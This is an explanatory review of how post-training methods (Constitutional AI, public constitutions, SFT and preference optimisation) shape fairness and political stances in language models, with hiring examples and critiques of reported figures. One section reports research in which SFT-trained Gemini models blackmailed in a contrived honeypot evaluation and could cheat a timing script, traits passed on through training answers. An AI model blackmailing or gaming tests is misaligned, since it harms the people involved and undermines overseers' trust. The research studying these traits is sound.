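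In an invented example, a manager with two equally qualified applicants for a sales job asks whether the man is the safer choice, since the woman has just got married. The helpful-only model might answer yes, on the grounds that she could soon take maternity leave. The randomly drawn principle might be the one on gender bias, which calls for the strongest argument that the answer was misogynistic. The critique could then be that the answer treats marriage as a risk in a woman but not in a man. The rewritten answer might recommend comparing both applicants' sales records, asking them the same interview questions, and checking discrimination law.

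Eight of the 16 principles mention racism, sexism or other social bias, so the chance of drawing at least one in four rounds is about 94%. But a later draw can also lead the model to remove something useful. In an example from Bai and colleagues about stealing from a grocery store, the fourth critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nothing suggests that a child is asking. The fourth revision no longer mentions that theft is illegal. The same principle could lead the model to remove the advice about discrimination law in the hiring case.

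The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Each revision was paired with its original prompt, without the critique or the principle. So, as with the PALMS position statements, the model could learn the principles only from answers that followed them.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking directly for a revision worked almost as well. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the improvement to moral reasoning in the critiques. Bai and colleagues kept them mainly because they might make the process easier to inspect.

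### Second stage: making preference pairs

In the second stage, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt, and a separate feedback model chooses between them. Its prompt contains the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16, and the two answers, labeled (A) and (B). The researchers record the probability it assigns to each letter.

Suppose answer A to the hiring prompt recommends judging both applicants by their sales records. Answer B says that marriage shouldn't matter, but suggests asking both applicants whether they plan to have children. Asking both the same question would still put the woman at a disadvantage. Under the principle favoring less racism, sexism and social bias, the feedback model might give "(A)" a probability of 0.4 and "(B)" 0.1, with the rest going to other tokens. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to one gives 0.8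 and 0.2.

Bai and colleagues used such numbers as soft labels, instead of simply marking A as chosen. With a target $p$ for answer A, the reward model's loss on the pair becomes

$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_\phi(x,y_A)-r_\phi(x,y_B).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference and $p$ is the soft label. For $p=0.8$ the best score difference is 1.39, and training beyond that increases the loss. With a hard label, the loss keeps shrinking as the scores move apart. Soft labels gave much better results than hard labels. In a variant where the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 fixed this by keeping the target score difference to at most 0.41.

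The random choice of principle matters more here than in the first stage because each pair is compared only once. Only three of the 16 principles on the second list mention racism or sexism, so our hiring pair has about a one in five chance of being judged under one of them. If the principle instead asks for the friendlier answer, the feedback model might give each answer a probability of 0.5, which would train the reward model to score them equally. None of the principles defines fairness, so the feedback model relies on whatever it learned about the word in pretraining.

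The rest is ordinary RLHF, on the 182,831 machine-labeled comparisons together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than an older one trained on human harmlessness labels, which had learned to give evasive answers. Asked the PALMS question about why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the older model declined to respond, while a constitutional model described racial bias in arrests, charges and sentencing. But the comparison was not quite even. Crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers when they labeled the older model's training data, whereas for the new tests the researchers told them to prefer answers that explained why the model objected. Part of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions to the human judges, and the older model might have done better if its training labels had followed the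 same instructions.

Too much training against the reward model made the language model preachy and prone to stock reassurance. When a user asked whether white people are superior, for example, it told the user that they were valued exactly as they are. The tests did not go far beyond the training data, since crowdworkers wrote new conversations of a similar kind. The crowdworkers also judged harmlessness as a whole, without a separate score for fairness.

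### Principles from the public

Written principles are easier to debate than thousands of private choices by crowdworkers, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out. But Bai and colleagues admitted choosing theirs ad hoc and suggested that a wider group write the next ones. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues tried this with 1,002 US adults, selected to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race, and they screened out people who had not heard of generative AI.

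Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. After the researchers had removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or unusable entries, 275 statements remained. A clustering method divided the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

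the product of the agreement rates in the groups $g$. The cutoff came out at 0.723, which takes about 85% agreement in each group if both like a statement equally. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree, the product is 0.57 and the statement fails, although roughly 83% of all voters support it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula protects the smaller of the two groups from being outvoted, but it does much less for a minority spread across both. If wheelchair users made up 5% of each group and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else liked, it would score 0.90 and pass easily. The formula also excludes principles on which the two groups truly disagree. One of the starting statements was that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and multiplying agreement rates puts proposals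 like that at a disadvantage.

The researchers next merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions to choose one response over another. They tried to change as little as possible, but even small edits affect what fairness means. For example, they merged "The AI should be fair" into "The AI must be fair and impartial". Someone who thinks fairness sometimes requires extra help for a disadvantaged group could accept the first statement but reject the second.

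The public constitution shared about half its ideas with the standard constitution Anthropic used for Claude. It put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. It did not rank its principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them.

### What changed when only the constitution changed

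Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution, using Bai and colleagues' method. Both models had the same pretraining data, human helpfulness labels, prompts, number of steps and random seeds. This is a cleaner comparison than the PALMS control, because both models were trained on the same task and only the principles differed.

"Collective Constitutional AI" measured social bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark in which the text often doesn't contain the answer. For example, an item might describe a man and a woman waiting outside an office and ask which of them is the secretary. The fair answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and picking the woman reflects a stereotype. The public model had lower bias scores than the standard model in all nine categories. The drop was especially large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on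 accessibility.

The other scores were close:

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 | 0 |

Elo scores turn pairwise choices into a scale, with Claude Instant, an existing Anthropic model, set to zero here. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The researchers label the last row of their table "harmfulness", but in the text they treat it as harmlessness and report a barely significant advantage for the standard model. The public model was therefore less biased on BBQ, but the people who talked to it did not find it more harmless.

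The BBQ result is good evidence that the choice of principles can affect fairness, and the improvement carried over to a question format unlike the training conversations. But each constitution was used in only one training run, so the nine categories that show an effect in the same direction all compare the same two models. A second run with different seeds might have narrowed the gap.

It is also unclear which behaviour improved the score. On a survey of political opinions, the public model declined to answer more often than the standard model, and its answers matched those of every US political group 2 to 3 points less closely. If it was also more willing to say that a BBQ text doesn't contain the answer, its score would improve without any wider change in how it treats people. That response would be correct on BBQ, but it wouldn't be enough for a recruiter who must choose between two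 applicants.

Huang and colleagues also did not measure whether the model followed each principle, as *C3AI* (2025) notes. *C3AI* reports an earlier finding by Kundu and colleagues that a few general principles about the good of humanity can produce a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones give finer control. A developer who cares about hiring would therefore probably do better with a principle about hiring than with a general one like "be fair".

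### Passing the bias test and keeping the association

BBQ tests for stereotypes fairly openly. Psychologists have long known that people who reject prejudice when asked can still show it in indirect tests. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort faces and words as fast as they can. They typically sort faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than with pleasant ones.

Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths adapted this test for language models. (The first author is not the Bai of Constitutional AI.) Their study appeared in PNAS in 2025, after a 2024 preprint titled *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*. They took 21 existing tests of social stereotypes and replaced the pictures with words. A model has no meaningful reaction time, so they looked at which words it paired. A prompt might list words about offices and households and ask the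 model to write a man's or a woman's name beside each. A model without the stereotype should give the office words to either name about equally often.

Most of the models that passed explicit bias tests still made biased pairings, according to the summary in *Could you be wrong* (2025). PALMS had already used a cruder method to find a similar gap between answers to direct questions and descriptions of groups. The training data plausibly explains both results. Its prompts are mostly questions and provocations that call for a considered reply. A bare list of words looks nothing like these prompts, so training did little to change how a model completes such a list.

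A biased word pairing is weaker evidence of unfairness than a biased decision. The task doesn't let the model explain or object, and a person could also link "office" with a man's name because the link is common in what they have read, yet still hire fairly. But *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, lists decision-making alongside word association and generated text as places where such bias appears, and warns that it can strongly affect decisions even when a model's language looks unbiased. For hiring, the direct test is to submit the same CV under different names and compare how often the model shortlists it.

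*Could you be wrong* also tested a simple remedy. After ChatGPT had made its biased pairings, the researchers asked how it might be wrong, and it immediately pointed out the bias. This resembles the critique step in Constitutional AI, but it happens during use rather than training. The model recognised the stereotype only when asked, so a recruiter who requested only a ranked shortlist would get the initial, biased answer.

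## Which training stage sets a model's stances

Constitutional AI trains a model in two stages, and the bias tests came after both, so they can't show which stage changed the model. Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models at regular intervals during training and asked each copy the same 550 questions. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets most of a model's stances and that preference optimisation on popular datasets changes them little. Their tables support the claim about SFT better than the claim about preference optimisation.

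### Measuring a drift

The questions come from PRISM, whose 8,100 prompts were written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o rephrased prompts that were statements as questions. The researchers then grouped the questions by topic, kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, and drew 50 questions from each. One is whether we should close the gates and stop immigration. GPT-4o also classified the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 of the same answers, and its labels matched GPT-4o's 93% of the time.

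A model's stance on a topic $T$ is a set of three average probabilities, $v(T)$, for support, neutral and oppose. The drift magnitude for a stance $s$ between two checkpoints, $t$ and $t'$, is the change in its probability:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s.$$

Suppose GPT-4o assigns support probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 to a model's five answers to one immigration question, for a mean of 0.40. Suppose also that the averages over all fifty immigration questions are 0.40 for support, 0.30 for neutral and 0.30 for oppose before training, and 0.28, 0.68 and 0.04 after. The drift magnitudes are then −0.12, +0.38 and −0.26, which sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The starting values are invented, but the drift magnitudes are the real ones for Llama-3-3B after SFT on the WildChat dataset.

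Drift time is the fraction of training steps a probability takes to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. It means little when the stance hardly moves. In one PPO run, support for immigration changed by 0.00 but still had a drift time of 0.34.

### Two SFT datasets, two sets of stances

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, on each of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, which often replied that it had no personal opinions. Among its examples that resemble the test questions, 72.3% are neutral. Alpaca pairs short tasks with answers from an older OpenAI model, and 67% of its relevant examples support the topic.

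The same base model came out of the two datasets with different stances. These are the changes for Llama-3-3B:

| Topic | SFT dataset | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | WildChat | −0.30 | +0.73 | −0.43 |
| | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| Economic and social policy | WildChat | −0.38 | +0.66 | −0.28 |
| | Alpaca | +0.03 | +0.14 | −0.17 |
| Immigration | WildChat | −0.12 | +0.38 | −0.26 |
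| | Alpaca | +0.15 | +0.01 | −0.15 |
| Gender and LGBTQ+ identity | WildChat | −0.02 | +0.30 | −0.28 |
| | Alpaca | +0.23 | 0.00 | −0.23 |

The share of neutral answers rose on all 11 topics after fine-tuning on WildChat. For example, Qwen3-4B originally answered the question about closing the gates with a plain no. After fine-tuning on WildChat, it said it had no opinion and listed arguments on both sides. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it called closing the gates a bad idea and praised diversity.

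The change was also fast. For Llama-3-3B on immigration, the drift time of the neutral share was 0.09, or less than a tenth of the run. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at that point, after 500 updates on 128 examples each, so the change may have been even faster. PALMS had earlier changed GPT-3's answers with 40 updates.

WildChat and Alpaca differ in more than stance. WildChat is about five times as large, and its prompts come from real users. A cleaner test would keep the prompts the same and change only the stance of the answers. Still, all four models moved toward each dataset's leaning in a similar pattern.

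### What popular preference data did

The researchers then trained the SFT models further on preference pairs, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 pairs of answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. The other was an equally large sample of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. They report little or no drift on either. For UltraFeedback, they give these changes:

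| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| | Neutral | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | Support | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| | Neutral | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |
| | Neutral | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

"Minimal" fairly describes PPO's effect on abortion stances, but not a shift of 0.27. SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, more than the 0.15 Llama-3-3B gained from SFT on Alpaca. The caption doesn't name the model, though the surrounding text discusses Llama-3-3B after WildChat. If the results are for that model, SFT had raised its neutral share on climate by 0.25, and SimPO reversed almost all of that increase.

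The share of neutral answers fell in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm. The chosen answers in UltraFeedback may be neutral slightly less often than the rejected ones, and a small difference can add up over 61,000 pairs if it is consistent.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to the value gap, the Euclidean distance between the stance probabilities of the two answers in a pair. If the chosen answer scores 0.7 for support, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for oppose, and the rejected one scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the distance is $\sqrt{0.6^2+0^2+0.6^2}$, or about 0.85 out of a possible 1.41. If the rejected answer scores 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1, the distance is 0.07. Most pairs in both datasets resemble the second case. Their answers differ in style or tone, so the loss rewards the model mainly for changing its style.

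### Pairs with a wide value gap

To test this explanation, the researchers took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had a Qwen model write two answers to each, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. For example, when asked how to fight climate change, the model listed strategies in one answer and warned of job losses in the other. The researchers then trained one set of models to prefer the supporting answers and another set to prefer the opposing ones.

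The table gives the change in the stance that the pairs favoured, for Llama-3-3B after WildChat:

| Topic | Favoured stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

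The DPO results are good evidence that the value gap matters. UltraFeedback moved support for immigration by 0.02, while the new pairs moved it by 0.53 with less than a sixth as many updates. The SimPO results are mixed. The new pairs moved support on abortion much further than UltraFeedback did, but no further on immigration or climate. SimPO also got fewer updates with the new pairs, so the wide gap may still have increased the effect of each update.

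The test questions cover the same topics as the training prompts, in the same chat format, so they don't test whether the stances hold under much distribution shift. A model that now opposes immigration in conversation might not act on that stance as an agent.

The text misreports some figures from the appendix. For DPO with the opposing answers chosen, it reports a drift of 0.46 in *support* for immigration, which would mean that training against immigration made the model favour it. In the appendix, 0.46 is the change in *oppose*, and support fell by 0.06. The text also gives SimPO's drift time for support on immigration as 0.34, but the appendix has 1.00.

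More importantly, the results don't fully support the claim that DPO moves a model only partway when the favoured stance was rare after SFT. On abortion, the opposing stance gained 0.90, so it must have reached at least 0.90. It also ended above one half on the death penalty, economic policy, gender and climate. Averaged over the 11 topics, DPO moved Llama-3-3B by 0.49 towards opposition and 0.42 towards support. Qwen3-4B fits the claim better, moving by an average of 0.23 towards opposition and 0.44 towards support.

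The figures on race are the least reliable. GPT-4o classified whether each answer supported "racism", and it is easy to mislabel an answer that supports fighting racism. The share of answers labelled as support rose by 0.18 when DPO trained Llama-3-3B on pairs that favoured opposing racism, and fell by 0.07 when the pairs favoured racism. The classifier may have confused the two sides, or the Qwen model may have avoided writing racist answers.

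### Why the three algorithms ended in different places

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small drifts to its penalty for moving away from the reference model. This is plausible, since reducing the penalty led to larger drifts. But in the appendix, PPO also produced large drifts in models that started from Alpaca. With the opposing answers chosen, opposition to immigration rose by 0.37 and opposition to progressive economic policy by 0.54. The tables for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B list identical magnitudes in every cell, probably because of a copying error, so it's unclear which model shifted this way.

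The contrast may arise because PPO trains only on answers the model itself generates. A model fine-tuned on WildChat gives mostly neutral answers to contested questions, so the reward model rarely has an opposing answer to reward. A model fine-tuned on Alpaca takes sides more readily. DPO and SimPO avoid this problem because their training data already contains opposing answers.

The three methods also ran with different settings. DPO's learning rate, which scales each update, was twenty times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers followed published recommendations for each method, so the comparison is fair for developers who use those settings, but it can't show that the loss functions themselves cause the differences. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that SimPO's fixed margin kept its drifts small, but varying the margin made little difference.

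They also say that DPO's training signal is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. The formula doesn't bear this out. The weight on each pair in the gradient, which sets the direction and size of an update, is

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(\log\rho_c-\log\rho_r)\big).$$

At the start both logarithms are zero, so every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$, however likely the chosen answer was. A common stance might gain more simply because the same change in odds can produce different changes in probability. If training multiplies the odds of the favoured stance by ten, a stance with a probability of 0.30 rises to 0.81, while one with a probability of 0.02 rises only to 0.17. The rare stance still looks weak in a plot of probabilities, even though training pushed both equally hard.

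Bhatia and colleagues say that a smaller $\beta$ in DPO keeps the model closer to the reference model and reduces drift, and they report that an ablation confirmed this. Their claim reverses the standard account, in which $\beta$ is the same coefficient that scales the penalty in the RLHF objective, so a smaller value should let the model move further from the reference model, as in the earlier worked example. For PPO, they describe the coefficient in the usual way.

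Their ablation result could still hold for a short run. A lower $\beta$ reduces the initial gradient weight, $\beta/2$, so training might stop before the model has moved far from its SFT starting point. However, common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which cancels much of this effect. A developer who wants to keep a model close to its SFT stances should raise $\beta$ and check the result, rather than lower it because of this paper.

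### SFT in Gemini and DPO in Olmo

Evidence from much larger models supports the claim about SFT. In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), Engels, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data alone. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

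The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and a programming task in which the model could cheat a timing script. The team also ran 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The SFT-only models and the production models behaved very similarly, which the team had not expected. They don't want to extend the finding to other model families, and say it may change in future versions of Gemini. The finding may also depend on what Google trained for, since the later stages may never have targeted these behaviours.

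Even when a study finds that SFT sets a behaviour, the behaviour may have originated in another model's reinforcement learning, because another model often writes the SFT answers. Models fine-tuned on WildChat, for example, picked up GPT-3.5's neutrality from its answers.

In another model family, preference optimisation had a large effect. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, an open model with public training data and checkpoints from every stage. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the work, describes a test of 43,960 queries, each involving an implicit choice between two of 265 values. A judge model scores how far the answer favours each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the scores into a ranking. The ranking changed markedly in the SFT stage that taught Olmo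 to follow instructions, and again in DPO. It changed little in the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

The two studies measure different things. A ranking can change a lot while each value shifts only slightly, and many of the 265 values in the Olmo test rise and fall with how often the model refuses. Even so, the results may have a common cause. DPO made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, and UltraFeedback made Bhatia and colleagues' models less neutral. Preference pairs that reward helpful answers could reduce both refusals and disclaimers, even if the two answers in a pair rarely take opposite sides.

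### Why deleting bad examples often fails

A follow-up post from Google DeepMind reports that deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly as a way to remove it. The team studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini: expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, doubting that the year was really 2026, and blackmail in a honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The team calls this evaluation highly contrived.

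Researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, varying only which model wrote the answers. When trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student model doubted the date and blackmailed. When trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from two other models, it largely did neither. Its distress depended much less on which model wrote the answers.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved roleplay. Using Gemini's answers for either subset and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the corresponding trait. Using Olmo's answers for the subset and Gemini's for the rest removed it. But when the team dropped the subset and kept Gemini's answers for the rest, the trait remained almost unchanged.

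When a prompt is dropped from the training data, the model responds to it based on what the remaining answers suggest. Those answers may contain milder forms of the trait that a filter misses, or the model may infer what kind of assistant would write them and adopt the rest of that assistant's character. The team can't yet tell which explanation is right and calls its results preliminary. Blackmail was especially easy to pass on, since training on Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts that involved refusals raised the blackmail rate.

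The experiment suggests replacing biased answers in an SFT dataset rather than deleting the questions, though fairness may behave differently from confusion about dates. If the dataset contains hiring advice from a model that favours men, deleting the hiring questions would leave the same model's advice on promotions, salaries and parental leave, and the student could pick up the bias from there. Replacing the answers with fair ones gives the student something definite to learn.

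### Working with preference pairs alone

Many developers start from a model that someone else has fine-tuned and can change it only with preference pairs. They should first measure the value gap in those pairs on the value they care about. A wide gap on other topics doesn't help, because two responses that differ on climate policy may not differ on fairness.

The second comparison is between the chosen answers and the model's own. *Where do LLM values come from* describes DPO training of Olmo on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. The chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, but the model became less safe because even the chosen answers were much less safe than its own. A fairness dataset can fail the same way. If the rejected answer is to refuse to interview women and the chosen answer is to interview them but ask about their plans for children, training on the pair could make an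 already fair model less fair.

Where the value gap between chosen and rejected answers is too small, a developer can have a model write opposing answers to existing prompts, as Bhatia and colleagues did, or select the pairs in which the value already differs. *Value Drifts* instructed the Qwen model to show its assigned stance in every response, but training on such answers could make a model partisan. If the target value is fairness, the rejected answers should include subtle bias of the kind a real assistant might produce.

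It also makes sense to use the chosen answers twice. If they are good enough to imitate, a developer can first train on them with SFT, then run preference optimisation on the full pairs. SFT makes the desired answer more common, which matters most for PPO because it can't reinforce an answer the model never writes.

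## Training on the fairness already present in preference datasets

A developer can search existing preference data for pairs that already differ in fairness, instead of writing new pairs. Arora, Schluter and colleagues did this for fairness, justice and 13 other values in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026). They selected pairs in which only one answer expressed a given value and trained models to prefer that answer, even if the original raters had chosen the other one.

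Fairness is rarely the main point of an answer in preference datasets. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 6,501 items from HH-RLHF with the main value each expressed. Justice and human or animal rights came last, at 3.1%, while information seeking came first, at 37%. Each item got a single label, so an informative answer with a passing concern for fairness would not count towards the 3.1%. Arora and colleagues allowed several values per answer, which gave them more examples of fairness to use.

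### From ordinary pairs to fairness pairs

They pooled the public datasets HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer 2 and PKU-SafeRLHF. A small language model, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3, then listed the values expressed in each answer, describing each value in one to four words. Its prompt came from the earlier study of users' conversations with Claude.

Write $V^+$ for the values found in the chosen answer and $V^-$ for those in the rejected one. A pair enters the subset for value $v$ if

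$$(v \in V^+) \oplus (v \in V^-),$$

where $\oplus$ means that exactly one of the two statements is true. If the value appeared only in the rejected answer, the researchers swapped the labels, so that the answer with the value always won.

Suppose a manager asks how to choose between two employees who want the same promotion. The first answer recommends comparing two years of sales figures, asking both people the same interview questions and explaining the decision to them. The second says that fairness matters and everyone deserves respect, then suggests picking whoever fits in best with the team. The original rater chose the first answer because it was more useful. If the extractor tags the first answer with "clarity" and "practicality" and the second with "fairness" and "respect", the pair enters the fairness subset with its label flipped. Training then pushes the model towards the second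 answer, although the first describes the fairer procedure.

The method discards any pair in which the extractor finds fairness in both answers. This includes pairs in which both answers discuss fairness but one handles it better, and those might have taught the model the most.

The table shows five of the subsets. Precision comes from a human check of the labels.

| Value | Value in chosen answer | Value in rejected answer (flipped) | Total pairs | Precision |
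|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6,286 | 6,132 | 12,418 | 69% |
| Justice | 1,859 | 1,731 | 3,590 | 79% |
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 66,509 | 38% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 1,780 | 97% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 637 | 99% |

The original raters preferred the answer that expressed fairness in only 50.6% of the fairness pairs, so training on their labels would have given a model almost no push towards expressing fairness. Along with the small value gaps in ordinary datasets, this helps explain why models learn so little about fairness from popular preference data.

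For the human check, the researchers took 100 of the winning answers from each subset and had each one annotated three times. Annotators saw the target value and three distractors, and ticked any that applied. An answer counted as correct if at least one annotator ticked the target. Fairness scored 69%, so no annotator ticked fairness for the other 31 answers. That score is weaker support than it sounds, because the test is lenient. If each annotator had ticked one label at random, at least one of the three would have ticked the target 58% of the time ($1 - 0.75^3$), though the low score for empathy shows that annotators ticked labels more sparingly than that.

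The check also covered only the winning answers, so nobody confirmed that the losing answers lacked fairness. The extractor's labels were free-form, so an answer tagged "equality" or "impartiality" could have counted as lacking fairness.

### What flipping rewards by accident

A rater's choice reflects many features of the responses. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) sorts them into style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Flipping a label reverses the preference on all of them. In the promotion example, the model learns to prefer the word "fairness" and also vague advice over concrete advice.

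Over a large subset, much of this cancels out. Let $q$ be the average lead in overall quality that the original raters saw in chosen answers. An unflipped pair pushes the model towards quality by $q$, and a flipped pair pushes it away by the same amount. If $q$ is equally large in both groups, the net push per fairness pair is

$$\frac{6286 - 6132}{12418}\,q \approx 0.01\,q.$$

So the fairness subset teaches the model almost nothing about general quality. The deception and violence subsets are less balanced, with net pushes of about $-0.23q$ and $-0.28q$, so they train the model towards answers people had disliked for whatever reason.

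The cancelling doesn't help with features that accompany fairness language in both groups. *RLHF-V* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text, distinguishes the behaviour people prefer from shallow features that happen to go with it, such as particular words. If answers that mention fairness also tend to be longer or to lecture the user, all 12,418 pairs reward length and lecturing.

A developer could avoid most of this by editing an answer so that only its fairness changes. For example, one version might recommend asking both employees the same questions, and the other might be identical except that it recommends asking only the woman about childcare. Writing these pairs takes more work than flipping labels, but a few hundred would give a much clearer signal about fairness.

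### Training with and without a prompt

Arora and colleagues used eight models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mistral Nemo families, with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Some were base models, some had been through SFT, and the "Instruct" models had been through full post-training. They trained a separate copy of each model for each value, using DPO with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

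They then gave every copy 6,360 writing tasks from IssueBench, which combine 212 political issues with three framings and ten templates. A task might ask for an essay on environmental sustainability or a bad rap about cryptocurrency regulation. The researchers tagged the responses with the same Mistral extractor and counted how often the target value appeared. These tasks differ from much of the training data in topic and format, but they don't test how the model handles disagreement or makes decisions. The extractor's mistakes also affect both training and testing. If it wrongly counts polite hedging as fairness, the training rewards hedging and the test scores it as fairness.

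The table gives the percentage of texts that expressed the target value, averaged over all 15 values. "Prompt" means a system prompt telling the model to express the value.

| Model | Original | Prompt | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| OLMo 2 Base | 1.9 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 18.7 |
| Mistral Base | 1.6 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 26.2 |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | 3.0 | 33.8 | 4.1 | 38.2 |
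| OLMo 2 SFT | 2.8 | 25.5 | 4.1 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

Training alone had very little effect on models that had already been post-trained. It raised Llama 3.1 Instruct from 2.8% to 4.3%, while prompting with a single instruction raised it to 16.2%. The two together reached 21.5%, with most of the rise coming from the prompt rather than the data. For OLMo 2 Instruct, the prompt alone accounts for 53.8 of the final 56.4 points.

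Bhatia and colleagues got much larger shifts from DPO, but they used pairs with answers on opposite sides of a question. In many of the pairs here, the only difference may be that a small model detected a value in one answer and missed it in the other.

Base models gained more from training, and combining training with the system prompt improved them far more than either did alone. This is most likely because every preference pair shows an assistant answering a user, so the training also taught base models to follow instructions, including the one in the system prompt. The format also differed, as the researchers used a chat template, the markup that separates instructions from answers, for the trained models but not for base models that received only the prompt.

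Arora and colleagues compared their models only with the originals, so they can't separate the effect of fairness data from the effect of more DPO on assistant conversations. A control model trained on randomly chosen pairs with their original labels would have helped. PALMS had a roughly similar control.

### Fairness at different values of β

The results for individual values come from the combined setting, averaged over all eight models. These are the percentages of texts that expressed fairness or justice after DPO with different values of $\beta$:

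| Target value | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 82.4 | 46.9 | 43.1 | 39.4 |
| Justice | 58.9 | 50.4 | 49.3 | 49.9 |

These figures don't isolate the effect of the data, because every model also had a prompt asking for the value, and Arora and colleagues' tables don't include a fairness score for the prompt alone. But the prompt was the same at each $\beta$, so the 43-point difference between the two ends of the fairness row must come from training. The direction of that difference fits the standard account of $\beta$ and counts against the reversed account in *Value Drifts*.

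Justice scored about 50% and hardly changed between $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, so training strength had little effect on it. The test topics probably matter more. Justice is an obvious subject for an essay on policing or taxation. Curiosity, by contrast, appeared in only 14% of texts at $\beta = 0.1$, although its subset had more than four times as many pairs as the justice subset.

A score of 82% is also not obviously desirable. Someone who asks for a bad rap about cryptocurrency may not want a message about fairness in it. The researchers ran their other tests at $\beta = 0.1$ unless they say otherwise, so it is unclear how much the model's other abilities would suffer at the higher score.

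### Side effects

Fairness was the second most common value in texts from models trained and prompted for justice, and justice was second when the models were trained and prompted for fairness. This is unsurprising, since people often mention the two together. The ranking also doesn't show how much either value increased. A larger study tests for such spillovers across 66 values.

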